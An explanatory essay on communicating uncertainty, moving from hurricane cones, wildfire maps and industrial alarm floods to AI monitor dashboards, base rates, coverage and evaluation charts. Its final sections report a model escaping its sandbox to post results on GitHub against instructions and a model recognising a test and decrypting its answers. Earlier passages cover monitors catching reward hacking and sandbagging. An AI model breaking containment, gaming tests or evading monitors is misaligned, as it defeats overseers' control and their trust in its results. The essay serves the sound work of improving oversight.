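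"Damage" could reflect either the storm's size or its strength, so Padilla and colleagues asked about them separately. They analysed answers from 179 students in Utah, who saw the storm's starting size or wind speed and had to choose its value when it reached an oil rig. Neither display indicated whether the size or wind speed would change, so the best answer was the starting value. At the centre of the forecast, cone viewers chose a size about 0.7 steps larger on a nine-step scale than ensemble viewers did, and a wind speed about 0.85 steps higher. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers and 39% of ensemble viewers said the display showed the storm growing, so the tracks made the error less common but did not eliminate it.

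The tracks also misled students when a location happened to lie on one. In a second experiment, 43 students saw an ensemble with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one they thought would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the rig nearer the middle. Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when it lay on a track, but in only 12 of 688 when the nearer rig did. The tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, so it means very little that one of them crosses a rig.

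In a third experiment, 35 students could answer that the damage would be equal, and they did so in about a fifth of trials. When they picked a rig and the farther one lay on a track, they still chose the farther one in 238 of 420 trials.

Moving tracks might reduce both problems. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg found that evacuation decisions changed less abruptly with distance when people saw animated ensembles than when they saw the cone. Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023) found that animated icons made people see more risk beyond where the cone's edge would have been. Some extra concern there is justified, because the storm's centre often ends up outside the cone. However, the density of the icons also affected how people judged the risk, so drawing more of them could change the message by accident.

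### The cone in 2026

The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) introduced a new official cone from about 15 May. It is solid white for all five days, without the dots that confused people in Florida. It shows hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings both inland and along the coast, with pink and blue stripes where a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning overlap. The Atlantic cone is about 4–8% smaller than in 2025, according to the National Hurricane Center (2026).

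Researchers tested an experimental version of this graphic on people in Florida and Georgia. *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (Florida State University, 2026) reports that the graphic helped them identify areas under a watch but not areas under a warning. It did not change how much risk they perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves. Elizabeth Ray, who led the study, said the tendency to mistake a wider cone for a bigger storm "can be hard to shake".

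The hurricane centre is also testing a cone made from ellipses, which separate errors in the storm's speed from errors to the left or right of its path. The storm's centre should fall inside each ellipse 90% of the time. People who assume the centre will stay inside the cone would then be wrong less often. But a 90% boundary will generally enclose more of the map than a two-thirds boundary, so it could make the storm itself look larger.

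Researchers know more about what people get wrong than about how to prevent it. The literature review *Design guidelines for hurricane risk forecast to non-expert users* (2022) found many studies showing that the public misinterprets hurricane graphics, but few that tested individual design elements. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that studied the hurricane forecast cone for two years, notes that most of the research covers non-experts and that less is known about industries that use it.

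### Wide bands, narrow bands and plain sentences

A display can also express uncertainty as a range of probabilities. In the wildfire game that Matzen and colleagues ran in 2024, some maps had three bands that each covered 30 percentage points, such as 40–70%. Others had six bands of 15 points or nine bands of 10. On some trials, a sentence gave the range without a map.

With wide bands, map readers were less likely to leave if the house was near a band's outer edge, where the risk was closer to the lower end of the range. The sentence didn't give the house's position, and the evacuation rates of people who read it suggest they went by the upper end. In the 40–70% band, this caution was correct, because leaving was the better choice at every risk in that range. Some map readers who stayed may have worked out that the risk was nearer 40% and still made the wrong choice.

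In all three experiments by Matzen and colleagues, decisions made from text and from maps differed more when the bands were narrow. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a house's position within a narrow band adds little information. The gap grew mostly because people using transparent maps evacuated much less often when there were nine bands. In the first experiment, the other maps differed significantly from text only in the 40–50% band. In Matzen's 2025 follow-up, text no longer led to significantly more evacuations once the maps had a dark background.

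In the 2016 wildfire experiments by Cheong, Bleisch and colleagues, which compared one text format with five kinds of map, people evacuated more often with text when they had plenty of time. Text isn't more alarming in general, though. In a similar wildfire task described in *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (2024), people saw the same probability as either a numerical frequency or an icon array, a grid of symbols with some marked, and they evacuated more often with the icon array.

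Maps can also help people understand how a forecast for a large area applies to them. In *Improving Weather-Risk Communication*, Gubernath, Meder and colleagues tested weather forecasts on 1,182 people in Germany. When the forecasts gave only numbers, people thought they were less likely to be affected if the forecast covered a larger area. With maps, a larger area no longer lowered people's estimates, and the estimates were closer to the forecast probabilities.

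### Planning a route through a flood

In *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning*, Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2019) asked 58 students to plan routes for delivering emergency supplies on roads that a flood might block, a harder task than deciding whether to leave a house. Each student saw 48 maps and earned 20 Australian cents for every route that stayed open.

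Risk builds up along a route. If a route has three stretches, each with a 30% chance of a blockage, the chance that all three stay open is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In one example, a 240-metre route through a high-risk area had a 43% chance of a blockage, while a 575-metre detour through a safer area had a 57% chance. A student who avoided the most alarming colour would have taken the route more likely to be blocked.

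The maps showed risk in six ways: red shading, blue shading, warning icons, circles, sketchy lines or stripes. On average, students chose the riskiest routes with red shading and the safest with stripes, but the difference was only three percentage points. They tended to choose more slowly and safely with the styles they liked less, perhaps because a difficult map made them pay closer attention. A responder with a 30-minute limit may not have time to study a display that closely.

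The number of routes that stayed open did not differ significantly between the styles. On the harder of two road layouts, students had more success with red shading than with blue, although red had led to the riskiest choices overall. When the difference in risk is this small, luck can easily decide the outcome. A safety team reviewing an overseer's decisions should therefore judge them by the information available at the time. If there was a 70% chance that an agent was stealing data, pausing it was probably right even if it turned out to be harmless.

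Small risks can build up over an agent's session. If an agent runs 50 commands, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 40%. If the screen coloured each command by its own risk, every line would look safe, so the overseer also needs an estimate for the whole session.

### Frequencies and dots

A frequency format expresses a probability as a count, such as "7 in 10". The count reminds readers that the event sometimes doesn't happen, and an icon array shows both the cases where it happens and the cases where it doesn't. The COVID-19 and volcano studies found that frequencies can make a risk seem greater than percentages do, but that doesn't establish that frequencies help people understand the risk better.

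A dot plot is a frequency format for quantities that could take many values. Each dot represents an equal share of the probability. Suppose a team forecasts how long a responder will take to investigate an alert and draws 20 dots along a time axis, each representing 5%. If the deadline is 30 minutes and three dots lie beyond it, the responder has a 15% chance of missing it. Counting three dots is easier than estimating the area under a curve, and the plot has no outer line that readers could mistake for the boundary between danger and safety. However, they might give too much weight to a single dot, as the students in Padilla's study did with single tracks.

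Dots also cannot show every kind of uncertainty. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the uncertainty that forecasters can quantify from their general confidence in a forecast. For example, if a team calculated its dots from last month's alerts and then started using agents for a completely new kind of work, the display would need a note that the forecast may not apply to that work.

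### What a monitor's "0.7" can mean

A monitor's score of 0.7 could appear on the screen in at least three ways.

| What the screen shows | How an overseer might read it | What the team needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | There is a 70% chance that this is a real problem. | Only that the monitor gave this score. |
| 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85) | The chance could be as high as 85%. | How it calculated the range, and what the range covers. |
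| 7 of 10 past cases scored like this were real | Most alerts like this one are real, but some are false. | What investigators found in enough past sessions with similar scores. |

A bare number is the easiest to misread, but a range is ambiguous. It might show how much the score changes when the monitor reviews the same session again, or how uncertain the team is about the true share of real problems, so designers have to label which one it shows.

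If overseers read ranges as people read the wildfire sentences, they may rely on 0.85 and believe that the session has crossed a paging threshold of 0.80. A longer bar for the range could also look like greater danger, just as a wide cone looks like a big storm. Making the central estimate prominent and adding a label such as "range over 10 repeat reviews" might help, but a team would have to test this. The team shouldn't assume that expertise will prevent misreading, because *Decisions in the Balance* reports that simple visual cues in charts of data over time influenced even subject experts' judgements of risk.

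The third version requires a calibrated score. To check calibration, the team could take past sessions that scored between 0.65 and 0.75, investigate a random sample of 200, and count the real problems. If there were 140, the sentence in the table would be correct. If there were only 30, the screen should show "3 of 20 past cases scored like this were real", even though the monitor scores those sessions at about 0.7. The sample has to be random because the sessions people have already investigated are probably the ones that looked worst.

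The hurricane centre similarly sets the size of its circles from past errors. Matzen and colleagues also made the probabilities in their wildfire game accurate. Of every 15 houses with a 10–20% chance of burning, two burned, or about 13%.

A figure that is calibrated overall can still be wrong for particular kinds of alert. Suppose the 200 sessions consisted of 100 alerts about data theft, of which 90 were real, and 100 about destructive commands, of which 50 were real. "7 of 10" would be correct for the whole group but too low for data theft and too high for destructive commands. The team should calibrate the two kinds of alert separately if it has enough cases. It should also show how many cases each figure is based on, because 7 real problems out of 10 are much weaker evidence than 700 out of 1,000.

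A calibrated score may still be of little use. If one session in 100 contains a real problem, a monitor that gives every session a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which session to open.

Calibration also goes out of date. The hurricane centre recalculates its circles every year as its forecasts change, and a safety team would need to repeat its check after a major update to the monitor or the agents. Until then, the screen could show a session's rank, for example "scored higher than 98% of last week's sessions". The rank is accurate without calibration, but the display should label it as a ranking so nobody reads it as a 98% chance of a real problem.

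## What does an alert mean when real problems are rare, and what does no alert mean?

Suppose AI agents run a million sessions, and 100 of them contain a real problem. A monitor catches 95% of the real problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. More than 99 out of every 100 alerts would be false, even though the monitor sounds good and an overseer who opened an alert might expect to find something wrong.

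### Why most alerts can be false

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the problem is present. Here it is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The monitor catches 95 of the 100 problems. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Of the 10,094 alerts in total, 95 are real, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real problems, is 0.94%.

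If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real problems the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table shows what happens when each of these changes.

| Real problems per million sessions | Real problems caught | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
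| 100 | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |

When real problems are rare, flagging fewer harmless sessions makes an alert much more likely to indicate a real problem, but catching every problem barely changes that likelihood. The last row shows the original monitor used where problems are 100 times as common.

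"False alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless sessions that are flagged or the share of alerts that are false. For the original monitor, the first figure is 1% and the second is 99%. A manager who sees "false alarm rate: 1%" on a dashboard could easily think that 99% of the alerts are real.

Readers can make the same mistake with test results. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI monitors miss misbehaviour and how often they raise false alarms, using 3,010 samples that pair misbehaviour with harmless examples. Pairing is a sensible way to measure both kinds of error, but it makes misbehaviour far more common than it is likely to be in ordinary work. On a test where half the sessions were bad, 99% of the original monitor's alerts would be real.

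*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several recent models on METR's agent transcripts, which human reviewers had labelled. When the models were allowed to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). If 100 of a million sessions involved sandbagging, the same rates would produce about 80 real alerts and 49,995 false ones.

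Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second conclusion holds only if the behaviour is fairly common. In the sandbagging example, the auditor would flag about 50,075 sessions if there were 100 cases and 50,000 if there were none, so a tiny error in the assumed 5% false-positive rate would make the estimate unreliable.

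Other fields have similar problems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies of hospital patient monitoring systems in which 86% to 99% of alerts were false.

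An alert that is probably false can still be worth reviewing. A session picked at random from the original million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a problem, while a flagged session has a chance of about 1 in 106. Reviewing an alert is therefore worthwhile if missing a problem would be more than about 106 times as bad as spending the time on one review.

Having a second monitor review the first one's alerts also helps. Suppose it reviews the 10,094 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the false ones. About 90 real alerts and 1,000 false ones remain, so more than 8% are now real. The second monitor helps even though its false alarm rate is ten times the first's, because problems are 94 times as common in the set it reviews. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both misread the same harmless commands, the second will remove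 far fewer false alerts.

### What a flag establishes

OpenAI offers monitoring to developers who build agents on its models. According to its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that the agent's actions need review. It doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. The monitor can flag legitimate work, and it can miss problems.

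A dashboard could show one of the original monitor's alerts in several ways.

| Label | What an overseer might conclude |
|---|---|
| Data theft detected | The agent has stolen data. |
| Possible data theft: review needed | The agent may have stolen data, but it is unclear how likely that is. |
| Possible data theft: review needed. About 1 in 100 alerts like this is real. | This is probably a false alarm, but it needs checking. |

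With the better monitor, which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, the last label would change to "about 9 in 100". The team can get this figure for each type of alert by recording what reviewers find, as it would to calibrate a score.

The status beside an alert needs equally careful wording. OpenAI's alerts include a field that shows whether a request has been paused. A value of "true" means only that the system registered a block. The agent may not have stopped, and stopping it wouldn't undo what it had already done. Because the monitor works separately from the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives. "Stop requested, check the agent" would therefore be a more accurate label than "Stopped". An alert may also arrive without a reason, and any reason given only describes the category, so the overseer has to compare the agent's actions with the work the user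 wanted.

### How false alarms affect responses

An accurate label could make people less likely to respond. Two decades of experiments have consistently found that people respond to fewer alarms when a smaller share of them are real, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk associate the effect with alarms that are real less than half the time, which people answer slowly or ignore.

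Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek studied the effect in four laboratory experiments with 256 people. In the first, participants had no way to check an alarm against other data. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most people settled on one of two strategies, and both involved leaving alarms unanswered.

This can be a sensible choice. If responding to a false alarm does as much harm as ignoring a real one, it is better to ignore any alarm that is more likely false than true. For an AI overseer, the harms are usually less equal, because spending a few minutes on a false alert may do far less harm than missing the theft of a database. So an overseer can't decide whether to respond from the positive predictive value alone. The alert also needs to show what could happen if it is real.

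Asking people to review everything may not solve the problem either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five of a coding agent's actions a day with one that sends 500. It models a reviewer who gets tired and increasingly approves actions without reading them properly. In the model, the safest policy is to send only some of the actions, because each extra one makes the reviewer less reliable on the others. The model used real scored data but no human reviewers, so a team can't use it to work out how many alerts its own staff can handle.

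### Alarms with several grades

A simple alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has several grades, which show how likely it is that the problem is real. Severity levels show how bad the problem would be.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. People did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a "signal", and an automated system told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily giving them more to attend to. But only four people took part, and the benefit over simple alarms appeared only when workload was high.

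A larger experiment in Berlin gave 60 people two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. They calculated and ordered supplies, and also decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had checked. The system had two versions, both of which produced 68 alerts in every 100 checks. The on-off version showed all 68 in red, while the graded version showed 16 in red and 52 in amber. Of the 16 red alerts, 14 were real. Half the people using each version could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

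| What people did | On-off: red | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when they could not check | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | less than 10% |
| Checked first, when they could check | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People who couldn't check made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarms. People who could check made far fewer errors with either kind of alarm, and the grades didn't affect their accuracy. In both cases, people with graded alarms completed more supply orders, probably because they spent less time on the alerts. They also trusted their system more, although it raised exactly as many alerts as the ungraded one.

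The grades had moved the cry-wolf effect from the red alerts to the amber ones, which people without the picture mostly ignored. This could be a serious problem for AI monitoring. Suppose the original monitor's 10,094 alerts consist of 100 red ones, of which 60 are real, and 9,994 amber ones, of which 35 are real. Overseers would soon learn to take the red alerts seriously, but if they learned to ignore the amber ones, they would miss more than a third of the real problems the monitor had caught.

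The laboratory results may also be too optimistic, because faults were much more common than they are in most safety work, and participants needed only one click to find out whether an alert was real. An overseer may need half an hour to work out what an agent was doing. Still, the results support giving overseers both a likelihood grade and quick access to the evidence.

The right number of grades is uncertain. With four, people might treat the lower two alike and the upper two alike, which would leave them with an on-off alarm. The grades also need to differ in how often their alerts are true. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the stronger ones were true. That difference is useful to a nurse choosing which patient to see first, although the researchers tested the alerts on old records and not on a working ward.

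A team can also rank alerts without hiding any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses this approach to find false alarms about AI agents. A person reviews the high-ranked alerts, but a high rank doesn't prove that the agent's action was safe, and it doesn't change the monitor's original decision.

### Alarm floods

Even correct alarms become useless when too many arrive at once. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disturbed several processes at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The operators tried to keep the plant running as the liquid built up. They eventually tried to send the excess to a flare, which burns off unwanted gas and vapour, but the flare system was overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way. According to Process Engineering's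 *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped. The explosion injured 26 people on a Sunday, when few staff were at work, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that their layout made it hard to understand the cause.

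More accurate alarms wouldn't necessarily have prevented this flood. When one fault disturbs a whole plant, hundreds of alarms can each report a real abnormal reading, and the operator needs to know what connects them. Similarly, a faulty software update could make 300 agents attempt the same forbidden action, and the monitor could correctly raise 300 alerts. A dashboard could group them under one heading, with the count and the time of the first alert, and still let the overseer open each one. The overseer has to be able to see that the alerts are grouped and to ungroup them, in case one has a different cause.

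IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 suggests that an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable for one operator, and that about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

Those limits are probably too generous for alerts that need a long investigation. If each takes 30 minutes, one responder can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. If the million sessions take place over 30 days, the original monitor would produce about 336 alerts a day, enough to occupy 21 responders for a full shift. The monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% would produce about 37, enough for two or three. A team can do this calculation before it sets a threshold. Alerts that nobody investigates do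 nothing to stop an agent, so the team should also report how many there were.

Good design doesn't always make a large difference to performance. One study comparing alarm systems for control-room operators found modest effects that depended on how complex the situation was. The researchers thought the effects were modest because the systems were generally well designed and the operators had plenty of other information, so they could adapt. An overseer with one alert screen and little other evidence may be less able to adapt.

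### What an empty screen can mean

A screen with no alerts can mean that there was no problem, that the monitor missed one, or that the monitor never examined the activity. These cases look the same unless the designer distinguishes them.

Map readers often take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, as many did with the area outside the hurricane cone. But an area may be unshaded either because the mapmaker found little danger there or because the mapmaker didn't look. Flood maps from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency label these cases separately. Unshaded Zone X marks areas of minimal flood hazard, and Zone D marks areas where flooding is possible but nobody has determined the hazard. The separate label gives homeowners in Zone D a chance to see that their hazard is unknown.

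*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when there is an alert, and reliance means not acting when there is none. An overseer may be sceptical about every alert but still assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears.

False alarms can also affect how people interpret the absence of an alert. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that when the risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more often both after alarms and when there was no alarm, apparently because the false alarms had made them doubt the system even when it gave no alarm. The extra checking might catch a missed problem, but it also takes time away from the alerts.

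A statistic about unflagged sessions can sound more reassuring than it should, because almost any selection of sessions looks safe when only one in 10,000 has a problem. The original monitor leaves 989,906 sessions unflagged, and five of them contain a problem, so 99.9995% are fine. But a monitor that never flagged anything would leave all million sessions unflagged, and 99.99% of those would be fine.

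### Coverage and random checks

Coverage, the share of an AI system's activity that the monitor examines, is separate from the monitor's ability to recognise a problem. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators check two claims separately: that monitors are in place wherever a company uses its agents internally, and that they would detect an agent that went rogue.

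According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's March figure of more than 99.9% applied to its internal coding agents, and the small gap was mainly in custom or local setups. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives METR's estimate for internal agent traffic more broadly as roughly 75% to 94% as of July 2026. The figures may differ partly because they cover different kinds of work, so a dashboard has to state which total its percentage is based on.

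The next table applies these coverage levels to the million invented sessions. It assumes that problems are equally common in examined and unexamined sessions.

| Coverage | Real problems flagged | Examined but missed | Never examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 94% | 89.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 71.3 | 3.8 | 25.0 |

At 75% coverage, a better monitor could find at most four more problems, while extending the same monitor to all sessions would find about 24 more. At 99.9% coverage, only a better monitor would help much. However, the assumption behind the table may be wrong, because unusual setups might have more problems than ordinary ones. The 0.1% of sessions that aren't covered could therefore matter more than their number suggests.

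Coverage can also differ in what happens after a problem is found. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three groups of requests: those the system can monitor and automatically stop, those it can monitor and send alerts about but not stop, and those it doesn't cover, although other safety checks still apply. A single "monitored" badge would hide these differences. The documentation also warns that alerts are not a complete audit history, so an empty alert log can't prove that nothing happened.

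To find out what the monitor misses, people have to examine some of the activity it didn't flag. OpenAI says its methods for evaluating its monitoring include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An audit can estimate the number of missed problems if it includes a random sample of unflagged sessions. The sample should come from a separate record of everything the agents ran, because the monitor's own log may leave out sessions it never received.

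A small random check can reveal that a monitor is missing many problems, but it is likely to overlook rare ones. If reviewers examine 1,000 unflagged sessions and find no problems, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 989,906 sessions, that would be nearly 3,000 problems. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original monitor's five misses, reviewers would have to examine about 446,000 sessions.

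Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total. They still need to include some sessions with very low scores, because the monitor may have missed some problems entirely. Planted test problems measure the monitor's ability more directly, since the team knows how many there are, but they cover only the kinds of problem somebody thought to plant.

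When there are no alerts, a dashboard could show "9,400 sessions examined, none flagged; 450 waiting; 150 not covered" instead of a blank panel or a green tick. Below that, it could show the result of the latest random check, the number of sessions reviewed in that check, and the time of the last successful test alert. Without the test alert time, an overseer couldn't tell whether the monitor had found nothing to flag or had stopped working.

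## How should evaluation results be charted?

An evaluation result is usually a rate over a sample of test cases. If an agent deletes files without permission in 6 of 200 cases, its failure rate on that test is 3%. A chart should show an overseer that rate, how uncertain it is, what the cases involved, and how closely they resemble the work the agent will do. A bar labelled "3%" shows only the rate. It omits the 95% confidence interval, which runs from roughly 1% to 6%, and it looks the same whether the cases came from real incidents or from a hastily invented puzzle.

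### No failures in 300 trials

If an agent deletes no files in 300 test cases, its bar on the chart has no height, and an overseer could easily conclude that it never deletes files. But an agent that deletes a file in 1% of cases would still have about a 4.9% chance of getting through all 300 without deleting one (0.99^300). The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an agent would delete files in about 10,000 of a million sessions.

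For *n* independent trials with no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how four results would look on a chart 10 cm tall with an axis from 0% to 10%.

| Failures | Height of the bar | Top of the interval | Failures per million sessions at that limit |
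|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 cm | 9.5 cm (9.5%) | 95,000 |
| 0 of 300 | 0 cm | 1.0 cm (1.0%) | 10,000 |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0 cm | 0.1 cm (0.1%) | 1,000 |
| 3 of 3,000 | 0.1 cm | 0.3 cm (0.26%) | 2,600 |

With bars alone, the first three agents look equally safe and the fourth looks the worst. The intervals show that three failures in 3,000 trials are much better evidence of safety than none in 30. A dot at zero with a line rising to the interval's upper limit would also be clearer than a bar with no height, which readers could mistake for a missing result.

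These limits are one-sided because the rate cannot fall below zero. Some software calculates a two-sided interval instead, which puts the upper limit for 0 of 300 at 1.2%, so the chart should specify the method.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a team runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent tends to do the same thing on every run of a scenario, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The label "10 scenarios, 30 runs each" is therefore more informative than "300 trials".

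### METR's time-horizon chart

METR publishes one of the best-known charts of AI progress, which plots models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version, which uses the same method as the March 2025 original with a larger set of tasks.

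METR runs each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that two numbers determine the curve: the horizon *h* and a slope *β*. With natural logarithms, if *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *p* is the model's chance of success:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

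When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success. If *β* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a four-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. METR gives less weight to tasks from the same family, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors stressed that the estimates are imprecise (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates this interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random and refitting the curve. The author did not know whether the true horizon was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval was unusually wide because the task set had too few long tasks to test such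 a capable model.

A logarithmic axis makes this uncertainty look more symmetric than it is in hours. The part of the interval above the estimate is about five times as long as the part below it on a linear axis, but only 1.5 times as long on a logarithmic one. Printing the limits in hours would help.

The clarifications also correct several common misreadings, which the table applies to an imaginary model with a five-hour horizon.

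| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for five hours. | The five hours are a person's working time. The model is usually much faster. |
| People can safely give it any task that takes less than five hours. | It fails about half of five-hour tasks, and some jobs are worth automating only at 98% success or more. |
| It has a five-hour horizon for every kind of work. | METR mostly tested software and research tasks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually. |
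| It is clearly better than a model whose horizon is 10% shorter. | The measurements are too imprecise for such a small difference to matter. |

Specialists can also define the measure loosely. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's figures, describes a model's duration as based on the longest task it can complete. A model that once finished a 20-hour task but fails half of its three-hour tasks would score 20 hours by that definition and about three by METR's. A label such as "Human working time for tasks the model completes half the time" would take more room on the axis but prevent this mistake.

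Readers can also give too much weight to overlapping intervals, since two models whose intervals overlap may still differ. All the models attempt many of the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all their scores together. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

The author still defends the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months. That trend can be clear even when each point is uncertain, because the horizons range from seconds to hours. An overseer deciding whether to trust an agent with a database needs a different measurement, perhaps the length of task at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. The author estimates that measuring this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks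 impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Bars that contradicted their labels

OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 in August 2025 included several charts of test results. FlowingData (2025), a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bars did not match their labels. On one chart, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

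Another chart compared how often two models deceived users, so a shorter bar was better. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0%, but it was shorter than the older model's bar, which was labelled 47.4%. The bars made GPT-5 look more honest than the older model, while the labels made it look slightly less honest.

The livestream showed the deception chart with a wrong label and another chart with wrong bars. Viewers could not have told from the charts alone whether to believe the labels or the bars. OpenAI's written announcement had the correct charts and gave GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5%.

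Software that draws the bars and labels from the same table prevents most mismatches between them. It won't catch a wrong number in the table, so somebody also needs to compare the finished chart with the original test results. A second person could cover the labels, estimate each value from its bar, and then compare the estimates with the labels.

Even a correct chart of 47.4% and 50.0% would have needed confidence intervals. If each model had faced 200 cases, each rate would be uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between 47.4% and 16.5% would be far too large to attribute to chance.

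### When a model recognises the test

A confidence interval covers only the random variation in which cases were sampled. It would be just as narrow if all the cases were much easier than real work, or if the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

In its December 2026 account of measuring alignment, OpenAI describes fixed evaluations as a way of "measuring known risks", but they can miss new ones. In July, OpenAI reported that staff using its long-running model had seen failures that its existing tests had not captured, so a chart of those test scores would not have shown them. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly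 on GitHub.

A model's score on a known risk or skill can also be misleading if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model identified the test and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained that way doesn't show that the model is good at searching.

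The ability to recognise tests is spreading quickly among AI models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. If a chart notes that a model shows no sign of recognising tests, the note therefore needs a date and a model version.

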